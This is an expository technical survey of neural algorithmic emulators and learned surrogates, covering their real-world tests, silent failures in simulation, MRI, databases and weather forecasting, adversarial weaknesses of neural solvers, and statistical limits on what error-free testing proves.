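Researchers have rarely tested emulators on real data, and He and colleagues note that most existing benchmark tasks are synthetic. One practical application they cite is in neuroscience. In *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2023) trained a network to imitate Ford–Fulkerson, a maximum-flow algorithm that repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and sends more flow along it. Their training graphs were synthetic and had 16 nodes each.

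The best version of the network also learned to identify the smallest cut, and it found every cut correctly in similar graphs of 64 nodes. Its flows were less dependable because they could break the rule that everything entering an intermediate node must also leave it. The researchers added a conventional procedure at the end to correct them.

They then used the network to label each vessel in three maps of blood vessels in real brains as a capillary, a vein or an artery. These types differ in width, and so in how much blood they can carry, which is why a maximum-flow algorithm seemed relevant. But the data included only each vessel's length, its curvature and the distance between its ends, not its capacity, which Ford–Fulkerson needs as an input.

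Numeroso and colleagues therefore replaced the capacity encoder with new encoders for those three measurements. They trained these encoders on a synthetic vessel map with 3,234 links and kept the rest of the network frozen. On each real map they ran one step of the imitated algorithm, then gave the network's internal numbers to a standard classifier as extra input.

About 95 per cent of the vessels are capillaries, so a classifier could reach 95 per cent accuracy by labelling everything a capillary. The researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on capillaries, veins and arteries. That strategy would score 33 per cent on this measure. The table gives results for the classifier that performed best with the emulator's help, and shows the effect of Node2Vec, a general method for describing a node's position in a graph.

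| Vessels in the map (millions) | Classifier alone (%) | With Node2Vec (%) | With the emulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| 3.1 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| 5.8 | 59.3 | 67.4 | 68.1 |

The emulator beat Node2Vec by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, even though only Node2Vec had trained on the real maps. The large gain on the biggest map is partly due to a weak starting point, since another classifier scored 64.7 per cent there without help. With a much simpler classifier, Node2Vec beat the emulator on the smallest map by 71.9 per cent to 67.3.

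*Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, presents this experiment as the first proof that such networks are useful in the real world. The results support a modest claim of usefulness, but they don't show whether the network can compute a maximum flow on a graph with millions of links, because it ran for only one step and nobody compared its flows with correct ones. The study also doesn't report results from running an exact algorithm on estimated capacities, so the benefit might come from modeling blood flow rather than from the emulator.

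The practical successes that He and colleagues listed in 2026 all date from 2021 to 2023. Some later projects have used less tidy inputs, but not real data. *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2024) connects an emulator to a language model so that the emulator can help with problems stated in words, but takes its test problems from a text version of the CLRS benchmark. Huang and colleagues worked on the encoder, which they say had received little attention because most research focused on the processor. They too tested their method on standard benchmarks.

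### A dispute over the bottleneck

If the algorithmic bottleneck is a serious problem, an emulator should outperform an exact algorithm when both depend on a network to interpret raw data. Ong (2023) tested this prediction in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, a Cambridge technical report based on an undergraduate dissertation, and found no such advantage.

The task used pictures of terrain from the computer game Warcraft II. Each map was a grid of tiles, and each tile had a hidden crossing weight. The system had to find the route with the lowest total weight from the top-left corner to every other tile. Part of an image-recognition network processed the picture, a middle component computed the routes, and a decoder produced the answer. Ong trained each system on 12-by-12 maps and tested it on 12-by-12 and 18-by-18 maps. A map counted as correct only if every tile's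 route was right.

In one version, the middle component was an exact Bellman–Ford program. This program consists of additions and minimums, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each cost would affect the result, which lets the image network learn through it. In another version, the middle component was an emulator of Bellman–Ford, trained on synthetic graphs and then frozen. Both versions did better than an image network with no algorithmic component, but the emulator did not substantially outperform the exact program on either map size.

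The emulator improved when Ong let its weights change during training on the pictures. But a graph neural network that started from random weights, with no training on Bellman–Ford, did as well or better. This suggests that the network's structure was useful and that first training it to imitate the algorithm added little.

Ong attributed the exact program's weakness to running only once, rather than to using single numbers. To test this, Ong had the image network produce several sets of link costs, ran an exact copy of Bellman–Ford on each set, and combined the results with a learned layer. This design did better than the single exact program and the frozen emulator on both map sizes. On the larger maps, it also clearly beat the networks that continued to learn. Each training pass through the data took 11.4 seconds, compared with 42.5 for the frozen emulator.

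Ong writes that the design preserves the correctness guarantees of the exact algorithm. Each copy of the algorithm does find the shortest routes for whatever costs it receives. But in a harder version of the task, where the system also had to break ties between equally good routes in a fixed way, some copies appeared to receive numbers that marked a tile's position on the map instead of its cost. Those copies solved the route problem exactly for the numbers they received, but that was not the problem the system had been given. The learned layer that combined the copies' answers had no correctness guarantee.

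The Warcraft maps are also an easy test of the bottleneck. The terrain determines each tile's weight, so one number per tile can hold everything that Bellman–Ford needs. Harris and Ross had no such number for a railway line. The experiment covers only one algorithm on synthetic maps, and an emulator might still have an advantage where the data are noisy or incomplete.

Ong's other experiment tested XLVIN, which Veličković and Blundell had offered as evidence for their approach. XLVIN learns to control a simulated system by trial and error, using an emulator of a planning algorithm called value iteration. Ong removed only the emulator. A randomly chosen run of the full XLVIN had a 0.51 probability of beating a randomly chosen run without the emulator, so the emulator made almost no measurable difference. A standard network from a public software library beat the full XLVIN with a probability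 of 0.73. These tests used simple control tasks, and Ong lacked the resources to try richer ones such as Atari games.

Veličković later co-wrote a 2024 workshop paper with Ong on running differentiable algorithms in parallel. He and colleagues cite that paper but still list the Warcraft comparison between emulators and exact algorithms as an open question.

### When to run the algorithm instead

In their March 2026 position paper, He and colleagues accept much of the case for emulators on raw data. They consider emulation most useful when inputs are noisy or incomplete, or when people can recognise a good result but can't state the goal precisely, as sometimes happens in chip design. They also see a use for it when problems come from a narrow source, such as a delivery company that serves the same sites every day. An emulator can learn patterns in those problems that an algorithm designed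 for all possible inputs would not use.

They find emulation hard to justify if a conventional method already solves the problem efficiently and its answers are easy to verify. They warn that in high-stakes settings that require a certificate, a learned replacement can reduce reliability and cost more to maintain. They add that researchers who only want to train a network through an algorithm can often differentiate the existing solver, as Ong did, instead of teaching a network to imitate it.

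He and colleagues want every paper in the field to answer the question "why not just run the algorithm?" Researchers would have to give evidence that neither a conventional solver nor a combination of solver and network is good enough. The proposed checklist covers five matters:

- whether the whole system needs to learn together from its final results
- whether the inputs are noisy or only partly observed
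- whether users need proof that an answer is optimal or valid
- how likely the inputs are to change after training
- what limits there are on computing power and response time.

The second and third items often conflict, because noisy inputs are among the best reasons to use an emulator but make it hard to state what a proof of correctness should establish. A company that needs such a proof may do better to estimate the algorithm's inputs with a network and run exact code on the estimates. It could then prove that the answer is right for those estimates and measure their quality separately.

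The brain-vessel study appeared before He and colleagues asked for this comparison, and it doesn't include one. The study could have estimated each vessel's capacity from the three available measurements, run an exact maximum-flow algorithm, and given the resulting flows to the same classifiers.

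## Learned approximations that failed without warning

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, compared a network with the exact code it was meant to replace. They ran both inside a simulation of a collapsing star, where the network failed in ways its test scores had not indicated. Researchers have found similar failures in medical imaging, databases, weather forecasting and neural solvers for hard search problems. The star simulation and the neural solvers were research projects only. Weather centres already run learned forecasting models, and learned image reconstruction is moving into hospitals, but even there most of the evidence below comes from researchers' tests, not from accidents in service.

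### A network inside a collapsing star

When the core of a massive star collapses, neutrinos carry energy through the surrounding matter and change its composition. A simulation of the collapse divides the star into cells. In every cell, at every time step, a conventional solver calculates what the neutrinos and matter exchange by refining a guess until the equations balance. No other physics routine in the program takes as much computing time per call, so the solver seemed a good target for a faster replacement. Thümmler and Kuroda recorded 2.74 million of its calls and trained networks to reproduce the results.

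The main network did well on recorded calls held out of training. It predicted the electron fraction, the number of electrons per proton or neutron, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On a second, finer simulation of the same star, the R² for the electron fraction stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, but the R² for the change in energy fell to between 0.06 and 0.32.

When Thümmler and Kuroda put a network with this 0.98 score into the live simulation, the program stopped within two steps because of errors in the network's energy predictions. In 59 per cent of recorded calls the matter's energy did not change, and in the rest it changed by at most 3 parts in 10,000. The network's error was about 5,500 times the typical change, and a later routine turned small errors in energy into huge errors in density. At least this failure was visible, because the program's checks halted the run. They fixed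 it by having the network predict only quantities it could learn and computing the energy from those with the simulation's own equations. The run then lasted 102 steps, whereas a full collapse takes 53,203.

Thümmler and Kuroda next tested whether accuracy on recorded calls predicted which network would last longest. Some of their fourteen networks had trained on a few cells in the dense core, and the others on cells from the whole star. On a common test set, one core-trained network had an error of 0.150 in the electron fraction and one whole-star network had 0.023, yet the core-trained design survived a median of 75 steps and the whole-star design 21. Across all fourteen networks, the rank correlation between error and survival was +0.73, so the less accurate networks tended to last longer. That correlation only reflected the difference between the two training groups, and it fell to −0.04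 after they controlled for group.

An engineer could not have picked the best of the fourteen networks from their test scores, although fourteen are too few to rule out a modest relationship between score and run length within each family. Two versions of one network, whose errors differed by 3 per cent, ran for 56 and 397 steps before failing. In another case, the same weights ran with two arithmetic routines that agreed to about 15 decimal places on each call. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other stopped at 293.

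### How errors build up in a closed loop

The simulation is a closed loop, in which the state the network produces at each step is part of its input at the next. Suppose each step adds a constant error b, the bias, and a random error of typical size σ. The random errors partly cancel, so after n steps they total about σ√n, while the bias totals nb. Over 6,000 steps the random error grows about 77-fold and the bias 6,000-fold, so a bias that is one seventy-seventh the size of the random error at each step catches up with it by the end.

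Thümmler and Kuroda found that their networks' errors tended in one direction. In the early phase of the collapse, the average signed error in the electron fraction was about a third of the average absolute error. The errors also grew, whereas the sum above is based on errors of constant size. The drift carried the simulated star into states that no real star passes through and on which the network had never trained. These states were 73 times farther from the nearest recorded state than recorded states were from one another. Recording more correct runs could not have supplied the missing training data, because correct runs never reach these states.

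A common remedy is a gate, a test that measures how unfamiliar a cell's state is and sends unfamiliar cells back to the original solver. With the gate, the simulation stopped crashing. But the gate sent back between 96.8 and 99.7 per cent of cells and took time to run, so Thümmler and Kuroda put the overall speed at 0.94 to 0.96 times that of the original program. Improving the network hardly helped. A network that ran four times as long as another before crashing still had 98.1 per cent of its cells sent back, compared with 99.7 per cent for the other. Thümmler and Kuroda also derive a formula for the share of cells sent back at which a gated network stops saving time.

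The silent failure appeared in a longer test, in which Thümmler and Kuroda ran two simulations from the same state for 6,000 steps each. One used only the original solver. In the other, the gate sent 99.88 per cent of cells to the solver and 0.12 per cent to the network. The second run never crashed, and its central density stayed within 0.2 per cent of the first run's for about 600 steps. The gap then grew by about 0.0037 per cent of the correct value at each step, and by the end the density was 19.9 per cent too low.

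Nothing in the output marked the density as wrong. The electron fraction and entropy in a sampled cell were off by a small, steady amount, so someone watching them would have thought the run was healthy. The gate could not have detected the problem either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.996 at recognising large errors but only 0.66 at recognising the small ones that accumulate. Comparison with a reference run revealed the error. Such a run takes as much time as the surrogate was meant to save, although a developer might need only a few before release. This one covered only the phase before the core rebounds, so how far the density drifted afterwards is unknown.

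In another experiment, after the rebound, a network updated the matter at every step while the original solver handled the radiation. When the solver ran at every step, the program crashed. When it ran only at every fifth, tenth or twentieth step, the program finished, but the central density was eight or nine orders of magnitude below the correct value, which is the density of an atomic nucleus. A simple limit on plausible densities would have caught that result, but not the 19.9 per cent error.

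Replacing the solver could also save little time. The solver took 16.9 per cent of the running time on the processor that limited the program's speed, so even a perfect replacement that took no time to run would have made the program only 1/(1 − 0.169) ≈ 1.2 times faster. With a network that needed 5.8 times less computation per call, the program finished in about the same time as with the solver. All these timings come from one program and one star. Thümmler and Kuroda expect better results where the replaced part takes up most of the running time, or where a network replaces the whole simulation, as in weather forecasting.

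### Medical images with missing or invented details

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly different spatial frequencies are present, and software reconstructs the image from these measurements. Taking only some of the measurements shortens the scan, but the software then has to fill in what is missing. Conventional methods do this by assuming that the image has a compact description, and many come with proofs that a small change in the measurements cannot change the image much. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans how to fill the gaps.

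In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six image-reconstruction networks, four for MRI and two for X-ray tomography. They chose networks with strong published results. On ordinary images, neither the networks nor the conventional method consistently gave better pictures.

The researchers then searched for small changes that would do the most damage. If A is the scanner's measuring process, x the true image and f the network, the measurements are y = Ax. They looked for a change r to the image such that

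‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small.

Changes that were almost invisible in the original image caused several of the networks to produce severe false structures in the reconstruction. The largest changes gave pictures that a doctor would reject at once. Smaller ones were more worrying, because the false structures could pass for anatomy. In one brain image, a small heart symbol that the researchers had added faded completely behind what looked like ordinary scanner noise. The conventional method still showed the symbol when given the same altered measurements.

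Two further tests needed no such search. In one, the researchers added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to see whether small details would survive. A network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. Another kept them clearly but was among the networks most sensitive to tiny changes, so a network that passes the detail test still needs to be tested for that sensitivity. In the second test, the researchers gave the networks more measurements than they had trained with, which should have improved the images. Three networks produced worse images, one stopped improving, and only one got better.

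A search for worst-case errors doesn't measure how often they affect patients, and Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show them to be rare. The networks they tested are now old, but Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) report in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that small, noise-like changes still make current generative models invent structures, and that the usual measures of image quality do not reliably detect these invented structures. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) examines why standard measures overlook small lesions that disappear.

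Averaging is one reason. Take an image of 320 by 320 pixels with a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 20 per cent of the brightness range. If a network erases the lesion and gets everything else exactly right, the mean squared error is

(100 / 102,400) × 0.2² ≈ 0.00004.

Another network that keeps the lesion but is off by 1 per cent at every pixel has a mean squared error of 0.0001, so its image scores worse than the one without the lesion.

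*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) says that learned methods have brought impressive gains in speed and image quality and are moving into widespread clinical use. It also warns that false or missing features become more likely as scanners collect fewer measurements. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a report of a real joint scan in which learned reconstruction inserted a false separation of the cartilage. A doctor who doubted such a finding could ask for a conventional reconstruction from the same measurements or for a fuller scan, but doctors have little reason to do either when the image looks convincing.

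### Database estimates that contradict each other

Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many records will match each part, a number called the cardinality, and uses the estimates to decide what order to do the work in. Conventional systems base these estimates on summary statistics, while learned estimators use a model trained on the data or on earlier queries. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) found learned estimators more accurate than conventional ones as long as the data did not change.

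The researchers then asked one learned estimator how many records had a value between 320 and 800, and narrowed the range to between 340 and 740. The true number fell, but the estimate rose by 60.8 per cent. This estimator used decision trees rather than a neural network, but four of the five learned estimators in the study broke the rule that a stricter query cannot match more records. Four also broke the rule that the estimates for separate parts of a range should add up to the estimate for the whole.

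Either estimate would look reasonable alone. An accuracy score doesn't reveal the contradiction because it compares each estimate only with the true count, not with the estimate for a neighbouring query. A tester can find the fault without knowing any true count by comparing the two estimates. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. Passing this test proves little, since an estimator that answered 1,000 to every query would never break the first rule.

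Conventional code can prevent some violations entirely, for instance by returning zero whenever a query's conditions contradict each other. Researchers were still working on the broader problem five years later, when *MonoM* (2025) proposed a way to make learned estimators follow the first rule more often. It notes that illogical answers also make debugging harder, because an engineer who sees a large error already has to work out whether the code is faulty or the training data were unrepresentative.

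A bad estimate can make the database choose a slow plan, but the user still gets the right records because exact code carries out the query. In the star simulation, by contrast, the network's output became part of the result.

### Weather forecasts and broken records

Conventional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They do the same job as conventional models with a fraction of the computation, although training on ERA5 means they are not strict emulators of a single program. Weather centres already use them in daily operations (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*).

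Learned weather models have a strong overall record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, the three learned models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly every lead time, and GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature better at most lead times.

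The researchers then kept only the cases in which the weather broke the local record for that calendar month, set between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 such cases for heat in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. On these, and on cold and wind records, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew roughly in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. A forecast that makes a hot day a few degrees too cool looks like any other weather map. Zhang and colleagues, who first circulated the result in 2025, concluded that the models have a structural difficulty in going beyond their training data.

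Several studies later in 2026 disputed that explanation. Part of the effect comes from choosing cases by their outcome. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, and that the record is 41. A model that minimizes expected squared error will forecast the average, 40. On days when the record is broken, the temperature averages 43, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. On days that reach 44, it looks 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the model uses the correct probabilities and makes the best single forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form.

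Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem, so they also tested cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, exceeded the record. HRES still came out ahead. But when Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, scored forecasts for 2022 in several ways, the ranking changed with the score. HRES won when they counted only records that occurred. The learned models generally won at longer ranges under a score that also penalised false alarms, and penalised them more heavily than misses. The miss and false-alarm rates in the study show why. They work out as follows for every 100 heat records that occurred, over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

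| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer HRES because it misses the fewest records, while an operator whose alarms each trigger a costly shutdown might prefer Aurora. They could not have made these choices using only the average error over a year.

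Newer learned models produce many possible forecasts and so give a probability that a record will be broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of these against the European centre's set of physics-based forecasts for 2022. The learned models did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range and record margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and the range increased. The study also found that changing the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the rankings of the older models. Scores against weather station readings are therefore a useful check, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that learned models tuned on operational data also beat the physics-based forecasts on these scores, including on records.

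In May 2026 a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted one of Zhang's co-authors as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. By October the evidence no longer supported such a broad claim, at least for heat and cold. It still supports the narrower finding that three widely used models, each giving a single forecast, missed most record-breaking heat despite excellent overall scores. None of these studies traces a failed public warning to a learned model.

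### Neural solvers under attack

In all these cases except the search for damaging scans, the difficult inputs arose without anyone looking for a network's weak points. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) deliberately searched for weak points in networks for satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, both of which conventional solvers already handle.

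A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An example is

(a or b or not c) and (a or c).

Setting a to true satisfies both brackets. We can delete b from the first bracket and add "not b" to the second, and the formula stays satisfiable because a remains in each. An attacker who knows one solution can make any number of such changes and always know the right answer without running a solver.

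NeuroSAT, a graph neural network, correctly classified 89 per cent of test formulas with 10 to 40 variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Geisler and colleagues used the network's weights to find the changes that would mislead it most. After they altered 5 per cent of the terms, it recognised fewer than 20 per cent of the satisfiable formulas. Altering 0.2 per cent brought that figure below 50 per cent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so a tester who tried only those would have judged the network robust.

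The wrong output was a plain "unsatisfiable", which is harder to check than "satisfiable". A user can confirm "satisfiable" by substituting a proposed solution into the formula, but one failed attempt doesn't show that no solution exists. The attack was less effective on formulas that really were unsatisfiable, where deleting terms fooled the network about 30 per cent of the time.

For the travelling salesman problem, the researchers added towns in places where the new best route was easy to work out. Adding town Z between neighbours P and Q lengthens a route by

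d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) − d(P,Q),

where d is the distance between two towns. Suppose that this detour is smaller than the one for any other pair of towns. Then the best new route is the old best route with Z inserted between P and Q. To see why, take any route that includes Z and remove it. What remains visits all the original towns, so it is at least as long as the old best route, and putting Z back adds at least the smallest detour.

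In one attack, adding five towns to 20-town problems was enough to make a network's routes more than 2 per cent longer, on average, than the shortest possible. A simple rule that inserts the farthest remaining town at each step comes within 2.3 per cent of the shortest route on unaltered problems. A second network had to determine whether a route of a given length existed. When one did, an attack made the network give the wrong answer most of the time. Anyone who has the known route can easily expose this mistake by adding up the route's length.

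These were research tests, and the attackers had full access to the weights, which a real adversary might lack. But the altered problems were ones a customer might submit. Too much added noise makes an image unrecognizable, whereas every altered formula or map is a valid problem, and a conventional exact solver would still get it right.

Geisler and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT further on altered formulas. Its accuracy under attack rose from 50 to 54 per cent across both kinds of formula, and its ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The remaining errors show the limits of repairing a network by training it on the failures that a search happens to find. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist, so researchers working on networks for aircraft collision avoidance have tried to prove properties for every input in a region.

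## What test results prove, and what remains when the inputs change

A test that finds no errors lets us set an upper limit on how often an emulator makes errors on inputs from the same source as the test inputs, though it doesn't prove that the emulator makes none. If the inputs later change, that limit may rise or no longer apply.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a company tests its route planner on n requests, each drawn independently at random from the same source as its customers' requests. Let p be the planner's error rate, the chance that it gets a random request wrong. The chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−pn). If p were above ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be below δ. After a clean test, the company can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

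p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. A network that makes no errors on 10,000 test requests could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, that could mean 300 wrong answers a day. A single error in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. The standard CLRS test has only 32 inputs, so a network that gets all of them right might still fail on 9 per cent of similar inputs.

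"95 per cent confidence" means that a planner with an error rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular planner meets the limit, which also depends on what the company knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated a probability of this second kind for an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program's reliability. They found that after any period without failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for at least as long again before it fails. By the same reasoning, a planner that has completed 10,000 tests without an error has an even chance of making a mistake in its next 10,000 requests, which arrive in under 15 minutes at a rate of a million a day.

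The formula also holds only if the company chose the planner before seeing the test results. Price and colleagues trained one adder with 1,121 different random seeds. Anyone who tested that many networks and kept one that made no errors would have to replace δ with δ/1,121, because at least one bad network is more likely to pass by luck when so many are tested. With 10,000 tests, the limit on the error rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Testing the chosen network again on fresh inputs avoids this increase.

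Emulator developers have a big advantage over most testers because the reference algorithm can supply the right answers. To bring the limit on the error rate down to one in a billion, they need 3 billion tests without an error. The processor simulator that Renda and colleagues imitated handles 1,742 instruction sequences a second, so one copy could produce 3 billion answers in 20 days. A random generator can supply the inputs, but the result then applies only to inputs from that generator.

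### Errors over a long run

Many algorithms take thousands of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. If each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a run of t steps has no errors with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. At an average error rate of one in 10,000 steps, a run of 10,000 steps has no errors only about 37 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this formula to find the longest run that succeeds with a chosen probability s:

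t = ln(s) / ln(1 − p).

A model that gets one step in 100 wrong has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it gets one step in 10,000 wrong, it has an even chance of completing 6,931. To complete 10,000 steps correctly in 99 runs out of 100, it can make only about one error per million steps. A company would need to test about 3 million single steps without finding an error to show that the model is this reliable.

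Real errors are seldom independent. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* reports how often a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the right next step from a correct state, and how often it reached the right final answer when it continued from its own choices. The tests used 150 graphs of the same kinds and sizes as the training graphs. The middle column below shows roughly how often the final answer would have been right if errors were independent, given the average length of a run.

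| Procedure | Steps right (%) | Runs right if errors were independent (%) | Runs right in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.0 | 46 | 95.3 |
| Depth-first search | 97.0 | 46 | 94.0 |
| Graph colouring | 99.2 | 82 | 86.0 |
| Borůvka's minimum spanning tree | 92.9 | 17 | 25.3 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 86.7 | 3 | 17.3 |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 87.7 | 4 | 14.7 |

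Breadth-first search completed far more runs than it would have if its errors were independent, because they fell in a few difficult graphs. It also completed more runs than graph colouring, despite a lower score per step. With Dijkstra's algorithm, the first mistake in a failed run came at about the fourth step on average. A developer could not have predicted these results from the scores per step alone, so complete runs need their own test.

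Errors can also become more frequent as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a table of words and numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, answering without written reasoning, got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 steps. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes a model made at step 100, and this was true of larger models too.

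In a test where models trained to reason before answering had to carry out many steps in one reply, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. These were the strongest models of 2025, and later ones may go further.

A step is also harder when its inputs come from further back. When Panda and colleagues let each calculation use results from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the most recent ones, average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points. The models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same reply.

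Accuracy on short problems can predict accuracy on long ones only if the model uses the same method on both. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as problems grow. On ordinary addition, the formula fitted two of three language models but not the third, Gemini Pro. It fitted Gemini Pro too once the prompt required a particular digit-by-digit method. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may otherwise use different methods for numbers of different lengths.

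### A million steps with voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small language model, solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt contained the strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

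Each call to the model covered a single move and included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system queried the model repeatedly for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw away responses that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. With this method, it made every move correctly.

If a single answer is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

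1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

Most responses had about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Without voting, a million-step run would contain about a thousand errors. With a voting margin of k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole run falls to about 0.1 per cent. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs should also be practical.

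The formula assumes that repeated answers to the same step fail independently and that every step is equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues found some exceptions, including a move that took 18 votes because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. From a single successful run, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such runs succeed at least 5 per cent of the time. Any stronger claim depends on the formula's assumptions.

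In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a puzzle where those assumptions fail. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The models almost never made mistakes on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors more likely on those few steps. If the right answer has a 40 per cent chance on each vote, it wins only 23 per cent of the time with k = 3 and less than 2 per cent of the time with k = 10.

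With o4-mini, voting solved the 12-piece version, which takes 168 moves, in 16 per cent of runs. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, which sometimes exposed a mistake. This method solved the 13-piece version, which takes 195 moves, in 76 per cent of runs. They also found that different models struggled with different steps, so a vote among several models might help.

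Engineers tried that idea long ago with conventional programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A reasonable amount of testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably not observe a joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times more common than if the versions failed independently.

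### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Let P(x) be the probability that the benchmark produces input x, and Q(x) the probability that x arrives in use. The error rate in use is the total of Q(x) over all inputs that the emulator gets wrong. We can write each Q(x) as P(x) multiplied by the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x). If the ratio is never more than M, then

error rate in use ≤ M × error rate on the benchmark.

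Suppose rush-hour requests make up 1 per cent of the planner's test and 20 per cent of its real work, and nothing else changes. They are then 20 times as common in use as in the test, so M is 20. If the test establishes an error rate of at most 3 in 10,000, the rate in use could be as high as 60 in 10,000, because all the errors might occur at rush hour. At a million requests a day, that is up to 6,000 wrong answers daily.

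This bound applies only if the right answer for each input stays the same. This is always true when an emulator imitates a fixed algorithm, because the algorithm returns the same answer for the same input wherever it runs. With raw data, the right answer can change. For example, a new speed limit may change which route is best for the same traffic-camera image.

The bound quickly becomes useless as the inputs in use diverge from those in the test. Suppose a map contains 100 roads with independent travel times, and some values of each are 10 per cent more likely in use than in the test. A map where every road has such a value is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely in use as in the test. Multiplying 3 in 10,000 by this ratio gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out because no error rate can exceed 1. A test on random additions has the same problem for the accountant whose sums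 always contain a long carry.

If the benchmark never produces an input that occurs in use, P(x) is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. A network could get every such input wrong without changing any test result. No number of tests on 64-node graphs with values between 0 and 1 can therefore limit the error rate on graphs of 65 nodes, or on travel times of 3,600 seconds. A company can still use the bound for familiar inputs and count all others as possible errors:

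error rate in use ≤ M × error rate on the benchmark + u,

where u is the share of real requests whose ratio is above M or has no limit. If 2 per cent of requests involve maps larger than any in the test, this limit cannot fall below 2 per cent.

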